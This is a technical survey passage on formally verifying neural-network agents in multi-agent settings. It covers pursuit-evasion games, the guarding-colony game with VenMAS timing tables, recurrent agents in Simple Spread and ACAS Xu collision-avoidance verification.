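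A game can have many equilibria, and finding the one with the highest total reward takes a lot of computation. Choosing the best equilibrium separately at each state, working backwards from the end, is fast but can give an arbitrarily bad total. In a second parking example, on a small grid with no neural network, one car following this method collected a bonus and then had too little time to park. Finding the exact answer means solving a nonlinear program that grows exponentially with the horizon. As a compromise, the researchers improve one course of play at a time while holding the rest fixed, and with this method both cars parked.

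### When one player has only percepts

In both models so far, a strategy may depend on the exact state, whereas a real robot is limited to what its networks output. The percepts in these models affect the available actions, the random changes and sometimes the rewards. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) limited one of the two players to what its network outputs and let the other observe everything.

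The uninformed player has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. If a pursuer and an evader both had only percepts, the pursuer's best move would depend on what the evader believed, which would depend on what the evader thought the pursuer believed, and so on without end. A fully informed evader avoids this regress because it observes everything the pursuer observes and can work out the pursuer's belief. The algorithm then has only one belief to track.

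Assuming that the opponent has full information suits worst-case analysis, because a strategy that guarantees a result against such an opponent guarantees at least as much against one with less information. But the assumption excludes two robots that both depend on cameras, or two aircraft whose pilots know only their own advisories. The researchers plan to study restricted games with two uninformed players, such as those in which all observations are public.

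Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and explores the beliefs where the gap matters most. Both bounds are valid whenever it stops. In the main test, a pursuer chases an evader in a square three units wide. The pursuer's network has 14 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer and maps its position to one of nine cells. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 14 lines can cut a square into at most 106 pieces, far fewer than the neurons' 16,384 possible on/off settings. The researchers found 48 polyhedra for this network and 50 for a second one that they trained to be less accurate.

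The pursuer earns 100 points per capture, and later captures count for less.

| | One pursuer | Two pursuers | One pursuer, less accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Discount per round | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Lower bound | 5.28 | 14.13 | 34.97 |
| Upper bound | 6.63 | 39.94 | 35.97 |
| Time | 2 h (timeout) | 2 h (timeout) | 3 min |

In these experiments, the second column comes closest to measuring how much computation another agent adds. The two pursuers count as a single player because one controller moves both. After two hours, the gap between the bounds was 26% of the lower bound with one pursuer and 183% with two. Yan and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the 64 joint actions. There would have been 256 if they had not removed the pursuers' diagonal moves. If each pursuer's position has 48 regions, the pair's joint position has 2,304.

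The case with the less accurate network was the only one to finish before the timeout, even though it has slightly more polyhedra. The pursuer often misidentifies the cell it is in, which limits its moves and leaves fewer regions to explore. The evader exploits this by staying in corners that the pursuer never visits.

In the other test, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. A network trained on real traffic data uses two successive positions of the pedestrian to classify them as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. There are only six joint actions, but no run finished within two hours. One run ended with a lower bound of 620.54 and an upper bound of 666.67. The researchers had chosen starting positions from which the car should be able to avoid a crash, so the upper bound never moved. A late crash would lower the value by less than the gap between the bounds, so the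 run did not prove that the car can always stay safe.

### Where the time goes

Yan and colleagues conclude that their algorithm needs a lot of computation "due to expensive polyhedral operations". Each update intersects many regions and traces them back through the physics. They also point to the many linear programs, which get bigger as the bounds improve. With one pursuer, the algorithm completed 169 iterations in the first 15 minutes and only 95 more in the next 105 minutes. A comparable algorithm for finite-state games without neural networks had a ten-hour time limit, so perception is not the only cause. Yan and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring polyhedra to reduce the computation.

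*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation done during play. In each round, each player solves one linear program instead of storing a complete strategy for every situation. The program's size depends on the number of states in the current belief. This method also avoids a computationally intensive step in earlier online methods, which estimate what the opponent could have gained in other situations.

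The online method still needs the bounds from the earlier algorithm. For a version of the pursuit game, Yan and colleagues computed these bounds with a two-hour limit and obtained 5.07 and 6.07. They prove that the resulting strategies are as close to optimal as the bounds are to each other. The method therefore saves memory and computation during play, but does not reduce the computation needed to establish the guarantee. They report no times for the online stage, and note that it can produce large beliefs and hence large linear programs.

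### Three or more players

The definition of these games allows any number of agents, but all the experiments have two players. One way to add agents is to divide them into two opposing teams, as with the two pursuers. The two-player algorithms still apply, but each team then chooses among all combinations of its members' actions.

Equilibria become harder to compute when every agent has its own aim. A standard method for more than two players considers each set of actions a player might use and checks every combination of these sets across players. An aircraft with three choices has seven possible sets, so two aircraft have 49 combinations in each state and three have 343. With three or more players, checking a combination for Nash equilibria also becomes a nonlinear problem. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe results for up to four users sharing a communication channel, but that model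 has finitely many states and no neural networks. In 2022, software for games with neural perception existed only as prototypes.

*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) presents a logic for games in which three players influence a system that moves continuously. The players take turns and have perfect information, so the games do not model simultaneous choices or the limits of neural perception. With three players, any two can form a coalition against the third, and a strategy that works against each opponent acting alone may fail against both together.

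## Two to six agents in a guarding game, and proofs for any number

Measuring how much harder each extra agent makes verification requires adding agents and changing nothing else. Kouvaros and colleagues did this with their guarding game, in which two to six identical agents protect a colony together. They also showed how to prove some properties for every number of agents at once, including colonies far too large to check directly.

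### The rules of the game

Each agent has a health level from 0 to 4 and starts at 3. In every round it either guards or rests:

- Guarding costs 2 points of health.
- Resting restores 1 point, up to the maximum of 4, if at least one agent guards.
- Resting costs 3 points if nobody guards.

An agent dies permanently when its health reaches 0. Each agent does better by resting while another one guards, but if they all rest in the first round, they all die. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma.

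The neural network decides whether an agent volunteers for guard duty. Its eight hidden neurons compute a score for guarding and a score for resting from the agent's own health. The programmed rules let a volunteer guard or rest, while an agent that does not volunteer can only rest. The researchers trained the network by deep Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. They trained it in colonies of four agents that all shared the network.

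In the guarding game, the growth in cost comes mostly from the agents' choices. Their perception network adds little to the difficulty of the proof because health is always a whole number, so the network receives only five different inputs and a table with five entries could replace it exactly. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) makes a similar replacement for larger networks, but its decision trees agree with the originals only about 98% of the time, so it relies on simulation to check that the proofs carry over.

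### Why two agents die and three can survive

The main property is that two given agents can both be alive after k rounds. It holds if some sequence of choices keeps them alive, even if that sequence requires the other agents to cooperate.

The answer is easy to work out by hand. If one agent guards while the rest of the colony rests, the guard loses 2 points and each resting agent gains 1, unless that agent is already at the maximum. A colony of two therefore loses 1 point in total each round, a colony of three breaks even, and larger colonies gain.

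Two agents can survive two rounds but not three. Each starts with a health of 3. If one guards in the first round, its health falls to 1 and the other's rises to 4. The healthier agent can guard next, which leaves both at 2. In the third round, any agent that guards drops to 0, and if neither guards, both drop to 0. If both guard in the first round, they do no better, because both fall to 1 and are too weak to guard again.

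Three agents can take turns:

| After round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Next to guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Agent 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Agent 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Agent 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Agent 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Agent 3 |

The health levels after round 5 are the same as after round 2, so the agents can repeat the cycle indefinitely. This assumes that the network volunteers at health 3 and 4. It must volunteer at 4, because the verifier found that two agents can survive the second round, and they could not do so otherwise. Kouvaros and colleagues do not list its output at 3.

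### Times for two to six agents

The researchers used VenMAS, again with a limit of one hour per run. The table gives the times in seconds. The property is false in the three marked cases and true in all the others.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 (false) | 5.49 (false) | 61.47 (false) |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
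| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | timeout | timeout |

The two-step column gives the cleanest measurement because the property is true in every row. At two steps, going from two agents to six multiplies the time by 57, or by about 2.7 for each added agent. At three steps, going from three agents to six multiplies it by 59, or by about 3.9 for each added agent.

Both rates are below the worst case, in which every agent always has two choices and each new agent multiplies the number of possible sequences of joint actions by 4 over two steps and by 8 over three. This may be partly because tired agents have no choice. If the network makes agents volunteer only at health 3 and 4, three agents have 86 permitted sequences over five steps, compared with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 in the worst case.

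Running time can grow faster than the worst-case number of sequences. At four steps, adding a sixth agent increases the time from 18 seconds to more than an hour, a factor of at least 200, while the worst-case number of sequences grows only by a factor of 16.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, write that verification times grow exponentially with the number of agents. Excluding the false cases, the times for two, three and four steps fit that description, although each column has at most five entries. The times for five steps do not fit it at all.

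### Why the times do not rise steadily

Part of the irregularity comes from mixing true and false cases. The tool can show that the two agents can stay alive by finding one sequence in which they survive, but to show that they can't, it has to rule out every sequence.

The same asymmetry appears in the mixed-integer program, which encodes the negation of the property. Here, the negation is that at least one of the two agents dies in every sequence. If the property is true, a single sequence in which both agents survive contradicts the program, and the solver can stop once it derives that contradiction. If the property is false, the solver has to find values that fit all the sequences together. This would explain why verification takes five times as long with two agents as with three at three steps, and ten times as long at four steps.

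It does not explain the five-step column, where verification takes 133 seconds with three agents and 4 seconds with four, although the property is true for both. Larger colonies may have more ways to survive, so that the solver finds a contradiction sooner. But surviving sequences are not rare even with three agents, since 42 of the 86 permitted sequences mentioned above leave both agents alive.

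Kouvaros and colleagues do not comment on the irregularity, and they report only one time per case, so the 133 seconds could be an unusually slow run. Akintunde and colleagues warn that the difficulty of a mixed-integer program is hard to judge in advance. Times in their later single-agent tests on slippery ice were also uneven. Checking the property that the agent avoids the holes and reaches its goal on the last step took 8.7 seconds for eight steps, 5.3 for nine and 31 for ten, and the property was false in all three cases.

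The times also reflect the method more than the game. Six agents have at most 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of health levels, with up to 64 joint actions from each. A program that recorded the combinations it had already reached would have at most a million transitions to check per round, which takes a modern computer seconds. VenMAS instead creates new variables for every step of every sequence and does not merge repeated states. It has to do this for aircraft, whose altitudes vary continuously and may never repeat, but much of this work is unnecessary in the guarding game.

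### One abstract agent in place of all the others

Parameterised verification treats the number of agents as an unknown and checks whether a property holds for every value. Checking colonies of two, three, four and so on one at a time would never finish, however fast the tool. All the agents are copies of one template, with the same network and rules.

Researchers had already proved properties for any number of agents without neural networks. Kouvaros describes such proofs about foraging and aggregation in robot swarms. They rely on a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking all smaller systems also shows whether the property holds for larger ones. No algorithm solves this verification problem for all systems, and some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros reports that a cutoff always exists in the fully synchronous setting, where all agents act in step.

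In the construction for neural-symbolic agents, all agents are identical, so what holds for agents 1 and 2 holds for any other pair. The verifier keeps those two as ordinary agents and replaces all the others with a single "zero-one" agent. Its state is the set of individual states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies, without a count of how many occupy each.

In a colony of 100 agents, if 60 of the other 98 have health 4 and 38 have health 1, the zero-one agent's state is {1, 4}. The state would be the same with just one agent at each of those two levels.

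The choices shrink in the same way. In the first round, the 98 agents all have health 3 and can each guard or rest, which makes 2⁹⁸ combinations. The zero-one agent has three options:

- **They all guard**, and the new state is {1}.
- **They all rest**, and the new state is {4} if agent 1 or 2 guards and {0} otherwise.
- **Some guard and some rest**, and the new state is {1, 4}.

Nothing relevant is lost, because the rules of the game depend only on whether anyone guards. The verifier also computes only one percept for each occupied health level, rather than one for each agent.

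### Why the result covers every colony

The proof that this works relies on simulation, which here has a technical meaning. One system simulates another for k steps if it can match everything the other does, step by step, with the same agents alive. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three facts for a property about two agents:

1. The abstract system simulates every colony of three or more, for any number of steps.
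2. For any fixed number of steps, some large enough colony simulates the abstract system.
3. Every colony simulates every smaller colony.

The first is true because a series of sets can summarise any colony's behaviour. The second needs a limit on the number of steps because the zero-one agent can split without end, while a real colony needs enough members to supply every group. A group can divide into guards and resters, and each of those can divide again a round later. With two choices per agent, k rounds produce at most 2ᵏ groups, so a rough count suggests that 2ᵏ agents beyond the original two are always enough.

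The third holds because the additional agents can copy one of the others. If agent 4 does whatever agent 3 does, the set of actions in each round stays the same, and the rest of the colony is unaffected.

These facts allow results to pass from one system to another. If one system simulates another, anything true in every run of the first is also true in every run of the second, and anything possible in the second is also possible in the first.

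To prove a property that must hold on every run, the verifier therefore checks the abstract system and the two-agent colony. If both pass, the property holds for every colony of two or more. If only the abstract system passes, the property still holds for every colony of three or more, so three is an emergence threshold, a size at and above which the property always holds. If the abstract system fails, some large colony and every colony larger than it can fail in the same way, so there is no threshold.

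A property that only has to hold on at least one run requires a different procedure. The verifier finds the smallest colony that simulates the abstract system for the required number of steps. If that colony has the property, its size is an emergence threshold. Otherwise, no colony of three or more agents has the property and there is no threshold.

### Finding a threshold of three

For survival over three steps, the smallest colony that simulates the abstract system has three agents. VenMAS took 1.46 seconds to find that two agents cannot both survive on their own and 0.30 seconds to find that they can in a colony of three. Three is therefore the smallest colony in which two agents can both survive. The three-agent run also establishes the same result for every larger colony, including one of six agents, which took 17.58 seconds to check directly.

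The time saved is greater at five steps. The runs with two and three agents took 195 seconds together, and they give the answer for the six-agent colony that VenMAS could not decide in an hour.

In this example, the zero-one agent is not strictly necessary. If the property holds for three agents, it holds for all larger colonies, because the additional agents can copy the others. The abstract system matters when one colony after another fails the test, because it gives a size at which the search can stop.

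Finding that size may take a lot of computation. Kouvaros and colleagues state that the size is two agents for two steps and three agents for three to five steps, but they do not report how they found these sizes or how long that took. By the rough count above, a less convenient game could need up to 34 agents for five steps, far more than VenMAS could check.

### The cost of the abstract system

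The researchers also tested whether two or three given agents are alive after k steps in every run, whatever the agents do. Checking this requires the abstract system. The times are again in seconds.

| Agents that must survive | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.60 | timeout | 16.90 | 20.59 | timeout |
| 3 | 1.75 | 16.03 | timeout | 42.74 | 2,196.70 | timeout |

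The property is false from the first step. All the agents may choose to rest, even those that volunteered, and then they all drop from 3 to 0. This can happen with any number of agents, so there is no threshold. Since dead agents stay dead, the property must also be false for every longer horizon, including those where VenMAS timed out. The remaining runs are useful only as timing measurements.

The run times are hard to interpret. In both rows, the runs time out at three steps but finish at four and five. Kouvaros and colleagues say that the zero-one agent makes these runs longer than the direct ones, which is plausible because it has more options per step than an ordinary agent. At two steps, the abstract system with two ordinary agents took 3.60 seconds, against 0.09 for a colony of two. But at five steps it took 20.59 seconds, less than the direct runs with two, three or five agents.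 The two sets of runs also test different properties, so comparing them does not isolate how much time the abstraction adds.

For systems that fit the model, the theory covers proofs that something holds in every run for any number of agents, but the experiments produced no such proof for either property. An engineer would want this kind of proof, for example that no two drones in a swarm ever collide, whatever they do. It would probably take longer than the checks in the table, because the solver would have to exclude every possible failure, whereas in those checks it only had to find one.

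Verification would take more computation if the states were continuous. In the guarding game, the zero-one agent's set never contains more than five health levels. If an agent's state included its speed, and each agent could choose between two accelerations, the number of different speeds in the set could double at every step. The zero-one agent would then need up to 32 network evaluations after five steps, which would undo much of the reduction in computation.

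### Agents that cannot see or count one another

The method assumes that the agents are identical copies of a template and all start in the same state, as the guards do with health 3. Drones that take off from different places do not fit this directly. The environment may start in many different states, but it has a fixed number of variables, so it cannot store a position for each of an unlimited number of drones. One way around this might be to add a first step where each drone picks its position from a finite list.

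Kouvaros describes methods for verifying swarms with several types of agent and for finding what proportion of faulty agents a swarm can tolerate, but those agents have no neural networks. Verifying a vehicle platoon is also easier when the vehicles are identical, because one vehicle's safety certificate can be reused for others.

A more serious restriction is that agents cannot see who did what. An agent's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions the agents took. Its network receives only its own state and the environment's as input. The model cannot express a rule that the colony needs two guards, because the set of actions is the same whether one agent guards or ten do.

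This rules out most collision avoidance. A VerticalCAS network, for example, takes as input the other aircraft's climb rate and relative altitude, which depend on what that particular aircraft did. Knowing only that some aircraft climbed is not enough to tell whether two of them are about to collide.

The restriction also excludes systems in which agents crowd each other. In the guarding game, a larger colony can always do what a smaller one can, because an additional agent can copy another without getting in anyone's way. Cars take up space, so two may be able to pass through a junction safely in the time available while a third would block them. A property that holds for two cars can therefore fail for three, and the proof that a threshold covers all larger numbers does not apply to such a system.

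The results also hold only for a fixed number of steps. The threshold for survival is two agents at two steps and three agents at three, and in general the threshold for six steps can't be inferred from the threshold for five. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable for neural agents in general, even for one agent in a completely predictable environment. To prove this, Akintunde and colleagues built a system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The digits of two real numbers store the symbols on the machine's tape, and each time step carries out one step of its program. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a system ever reaches a given state could also decide whether any program ever halts, which is impossible.

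The argument needs numbers with unlimited digits, so it does not apply to the guarding game, which has only five health levels. In that game, the repeating cycle of three guards proves indefinite survival, provided the network volunteers at health 3. Some systems with continuous states also allow proofs without a time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* verifies properties such as whether an agent always stays in a safe region.

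Finally, the logic can express what happens in some run or in every run, but not what one agent can ensure whatever the others do. For example, three guards can survive if they take turns, but if two of them always rest, the third cannot keep the colony alive. Kouvaros and colleagues leave such strategic properties to future work, although VenMAS could check them for two aircraft.

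## Two and four agents with recurrent networks

The networks for the guards and the aircraft compute each output from the current input alone. A recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as an extra input at the next. A robot that observes only positions needs some memory of this kind to estimate how fast its neighbours are moving, because their positions at a single moment don't determine their speeds.

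In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti present a method for verifying several of these agents together and test it on teams of two and four. Each network chooses its agent's action directly, so there are no programmed rules and no choice between permitted actions. The uncertainty comes from the starting state and, in some tests, from environmental conditions such as wind.

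### Why memory adds cost

A recurrent network's memory enlarges the agent's state. An agent that moves in a plane and has two recurrent layers of eight units needs two numbers for its position and sixteen for its memory. The memory also depends on every observation so far, so a verifier cannot analyse a late step without working out which memory values the earlier steps could have produced.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, handled recurrence by unrolling the network. For each step, they wrote out an ordinary network that takes in the whole history of observations and recomputes the memory from the beginning. The first step needs one copy of the recurrent layer, the second needs two, and so on, for a total of 36 copies over eight steps. When they tested this on a pendulum controlled by a network with 16 recurrent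 units, the program had 273 variables for one step and 4,970 for eight.

Those figures are for the better of two ways to unroll, which carries each observation forward unchanged until the network uses it. The alternative multiplies every observation by the network's weights at the start, so it carries forward 16 numbers instead of 2. This raised the number of variables at eight steps to 11,130. On four eight-step problems, the solver took between 240 and 693 seconds each, compared with about 0.7 seconds each using the first method.

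Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed the repetition with a recursive encoding. In a recurrent layer, the memory h at step t is

hₜ = max(0, W·xₜ + V·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where x is the layer's input and W, V and b are fixed numbers from training. The program already contains variables for the previous memory, so it can refer to them instead of recomputing them. Each step then adds one copy of the network, and eight steps need 8 copies instead of 36. The program grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can still grow exponentially.

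### A property that bounds cannot settle

The 2025 method combines the recursive encoding with two other techniques. One is bound propagation through time, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the agents' memories and surroundings, one time step at a time. It is fast and sound, but it returns "unknown" if the final bounds are too loose.

A small network from the paper shows how this happens. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at every step. Its memory is a single number, z, which starts at 0:

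- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

The property is that the memory z is at most 2 after three steps. The separate bounds on y₁ (between 0 and 1) and y₂ (between 0 and 2) allow y₁ − y₂ to be as high as 1. They therefore allow the memory to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3, so the property remains undecided.

In fact, z is always zero. Since the inputs are never negative, y₂ is always x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is at least as large as x₁, then y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁, and otherwise it equals −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so nothing is added to the memory. The exact program, which uses the big-M encoding for each ReLU, keeps the connection between y₁ and y₂, so the solver can prove the property.

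Tighter bounds only postpone the problem. The linear relaxation from the two-neuron example gives y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which limits the rise in z to one half per step. That is enough to prove the property for up to four steps but not five.

The remaining technique, adaptive splitting, uses the bounds to simplify the exact program before the solver starts. The sum inside y₂ can never be negative, so that neuron is always on and needs no switch. Over three steps, this reduces the switches from nine to six and the number of possible settings from 512 to 64. The tool tries bound propagation first and solves the exact program only if bound propagation returns "unknown".

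### What better algorithms gain with one agent

The researchers compared the three generations of methods on a simulated lunar lander, a single agent whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to verify is that the lander's tilt is below a given angle after a given number of steps. The simulator's physics uses trigonometric functions, which a linear program cannot contain, so the results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. The table gives the times in seconds for an angle of 9 degrees, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

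| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | Recursive encoding with bounds and splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1,724.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | timeout | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 8 | timeout | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

At five steps, the recursive encoding is about 100 times faster than unrolling, and bounds and splitting reduce the time by a further 38%. Bound propagation alone settled the one-step and two-step cases. At ten steps, the gain over the 2023 method is a factor of 3.5 to 4 for the three angles the researchers tried, which is smaller than the roughly tenfold gain they describe for longer horizons.

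Between 5 and 10 steps, the time roughly doubles with each step for the 2023 method and grows by a factor of about 1.6 for the new one. If those rates continued, the 2023 method would reach the time limit at about 12 steps and the new one at about 16. Better algorithms would then have extended the one-agent horizon from 5 steps to about 16 in six years.

### Simple Spread

The multi-agent test uses Simple Spread, a standard exercise for learning agents in which n agents must cover n landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all the agents and landmarks (4n numbers) and moves left, right, up or down, or stays put. Every network has two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents can start anywhere in a square two units wide.

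The researchers verified teams of two and four. The figures below follow from the set-up.

| | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 2 | 4 |
| Inputs to each network | 8 | 16 |
| Numbers for the agents' positions | 4 | 8 |
| Numbers for the agents' memories | 32 | 64 |
| Switches for the recurrent layers in one step, at most | 32 | 64 |
| Joint actions in one step, at most | 25 | 625 |

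Although each network picks a single action, different starting positions can lead to different actions, so the solver may still have to check many of the joint actions in the last row.

Both properties concern only the first agent. The liveness property holds if, from every step up to t, the agent is at a landmark at some point in the next t steps. The stability property holds if, starting at some step up to t, the agent stays at a landmark for t steps. The researchers checked each property for t from 0 to 9. The two limits add up, so at t = 9 the properties involve states up to 18 steps ahead. Neither property covers collisions or whether the team occupies all the landmarks. The other agents matter only because the first agent's network takes their positions as input.

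The paper plots running time against t for both team sizes and both properties, on a base-2 logarithmic scale from 4 to about 16,000 seconds. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and the researchers report that the time grows almost exponentially with t. They give no rate of growth with the number of agents. Every case needed the exact encoding.

The reported answers are inconsistent. The paper reports that the stability property is true and the liveness property false for both team sizes, but an agent that stays at a landmark for t steps also satisfies the liveness property, because every period of t steps that the property covers overlaps with the stay. The properties' labels may be swapped, in which case the reported times would still be valid but each would belong to the other property.

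### Why two team sizes do not give a growth law

Many different growth curves can fit verification times measured only for two and four agents. If, for example, four agents took 16 times as long as two, the time could be proportional to n⁴ or to 4ⁿ, where n is the number of agents. Ten agents would take 625 times as long as two under the first formula and more than 65,000 times as long under the second.

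The comparison also changes more than the number of agents. The larger team has more landmarks, in different places, so the first agent has more ways to satisfy the property. The larger team's networks also have twice as many inputs, so they had to be trained separately, which can greatly affect verification time. In another of the researchers' tests, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, they trained two networks with 32 recurrent units each. Verification took 5 to 12 seconds for each of four angle limits when the units were in two layers, but timed out on two of the four when all the units were in one layer.

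### Checking each agent separately

One way to avoid combining all the agents' states and actions is to give each agent its own requirement and count the team as safe if every agent meets it. The work then grows linearly with the number of agents. However, these separate checks are not always enough, since two robots may each be right to enter an empty junction and still collide if they enter together. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) leaves open when such checks are enough to make the whole team safe. It lists recurrent networks and multi-agent systems as the two settings that most clearly expose the limits of current methods.

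*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) applies this approach to two agents that push a box together. Each agent should choose to push when it stands in front of the box. The method estimates how often an agent's memory leads it to choose another action. It draws random memories, discards those that a trained classifier classifies as impossible in that situation, and counts the wrong actions among the rest.

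In a small single-agent navigation task, using the classifier to discard impossible memories lowered the estimated failure rate from 24% to 1.4%, which matched the result of an exact calculation. The exact calculation took 223 seconds for a network with 4 recurrent units and 1,051 seconds for one with 8 units in a larger grid. With 12 units in an even larger grid, it hit a 45-minute limit. Once the classifier was ready, sampling took a few hundredths of a second in each case.

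The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. For the two agents in the larger box-pushing task, the estimated failure rate is 1.7%, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be as low as zero or as high as nearly 4%. The estimate also depends on how well training covered the memories that can occur, and it covers only single decisions in given situations, not the team's behaviour over time.

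### Properties without a time limit

Without a limit on the number of steps, the verification problem is undecidable in general. The proof by Akintunde and colleagues, which simulates a Turing machine, concerns agents without memory. The full version of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* disputes that proof in a footnote and proves undecidability for agents with memory.

Memory makes the result easier to understand because one number can hold an entire history, as *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) describes. If an agent receives a 1 or a 2 at each step, a ReLU neuron can store a sequence of any length by multiplying its previous value by 3 and adding the new symbol. The sequence 1, 2, 2 produces the values 1, 5 and 17, and 17 written in base 3 is 122.

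A network that can also read and change such digits can run any computer program. Chen and colleagues cite a 1995 construction by Siegelmann and Sontag in which 886 recurrent units carry out one step of a Turing machine per time step. Two ReLUs can reproduce the activation function it uses. Determining whether an agent with such a network ever takes a certain action is equivalent to determining whether a program ever halts.

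Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so their memory has a finite number of possible states. This makes the problem decidable in theory but helps little in practice, because a memory of just sixteen 32-bit numbers can have 2⁵¹² states.

Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular system. One method looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states and memories that contains every possible start and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. The researchers used this method to prove that the cart with the two-layer network keeps its pole balanced indefinitely. To refute a claim that an agent eventually reaches a goal, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. The agent's memory must also return to its earlier value, or the run might not repeat. They applied these methods only to single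 agents, and all their multi-agent results have a fixed horizon.

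## ACAS Xu networks and scenarios with several aircraft in the Verse tool

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for large drones. It advises turns, whereas VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. Its designers computed in advance how good each advisory would be in each situation and stored the scores in a lookup table of 600 million numbers. According to *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), the table takes up about 2 GB, which may be too much for the certified computers on a drone. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table and take up only about 5 MB.

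The closed-loop studies of these networks model one equipped drone, the ownship, and one intruder that never reacts to it. Researchers have used the multi-agent tool Verse to verify scenarios with up to nine vehicles that react to one another, but almost all of these vehicles make decisions with hand-written rules rather than learned networks.

### How the active network switches

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes in five numbers:

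- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

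At each step, the system uses the network that matches the last advisory and whose time value is closest to the current one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reconstructs a 75-second encounter in which the system used ten different networks in turn. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, the time value is always zero and the system needs only five of the 45 networks.

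### Proofs from limited sets of starting positions

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified those five networks, including the switching between them, in ten same-altitude encounters. The aircraft approach each other head-on, from the side or in a tail chase. Both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, and the ownship receives a new advisory every two seconds. The starting position is uncertain, for example by 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other.

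Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten cases safe. Both propagate sets of states forward in time as polyhedra, which record how the variables depend on one another. An earlier method based on intervals had verified only 75% of the starting area in the seven cases where the intruder comes from the side. The ten cases are samples, however, so most of the system's operating range remains unchecked.

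### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran set out to cover the whole range. Instead of following encounters forward, they started from the collisions and computed which earlier states lead to them. Such a collection of states is a backprojection set. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells by relative position, relative heading, the two speeds, the last advisory and whether the altitude difference is changing. A collision means less than 500 ft of horizontal distance with no vertical separation.
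2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. The last advisory fixes the ownship's turn rate, which makes this step linear.
3. Round the earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the states in which a network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range. In the first case the collision cannot happen, and in the second the algorithm has found a complete path to it.

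The networks only have to be run, not encoded as constraints, so their size and type matter little. However, a proof applies to a modified system whose networks receive rounded inputs. A path to a collision can be replayed on the original networks to check whether it is real.

The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the ownship follows each advisory immediately. These assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, but the search still usually took less than a minute to find one that also happens with the original networks.

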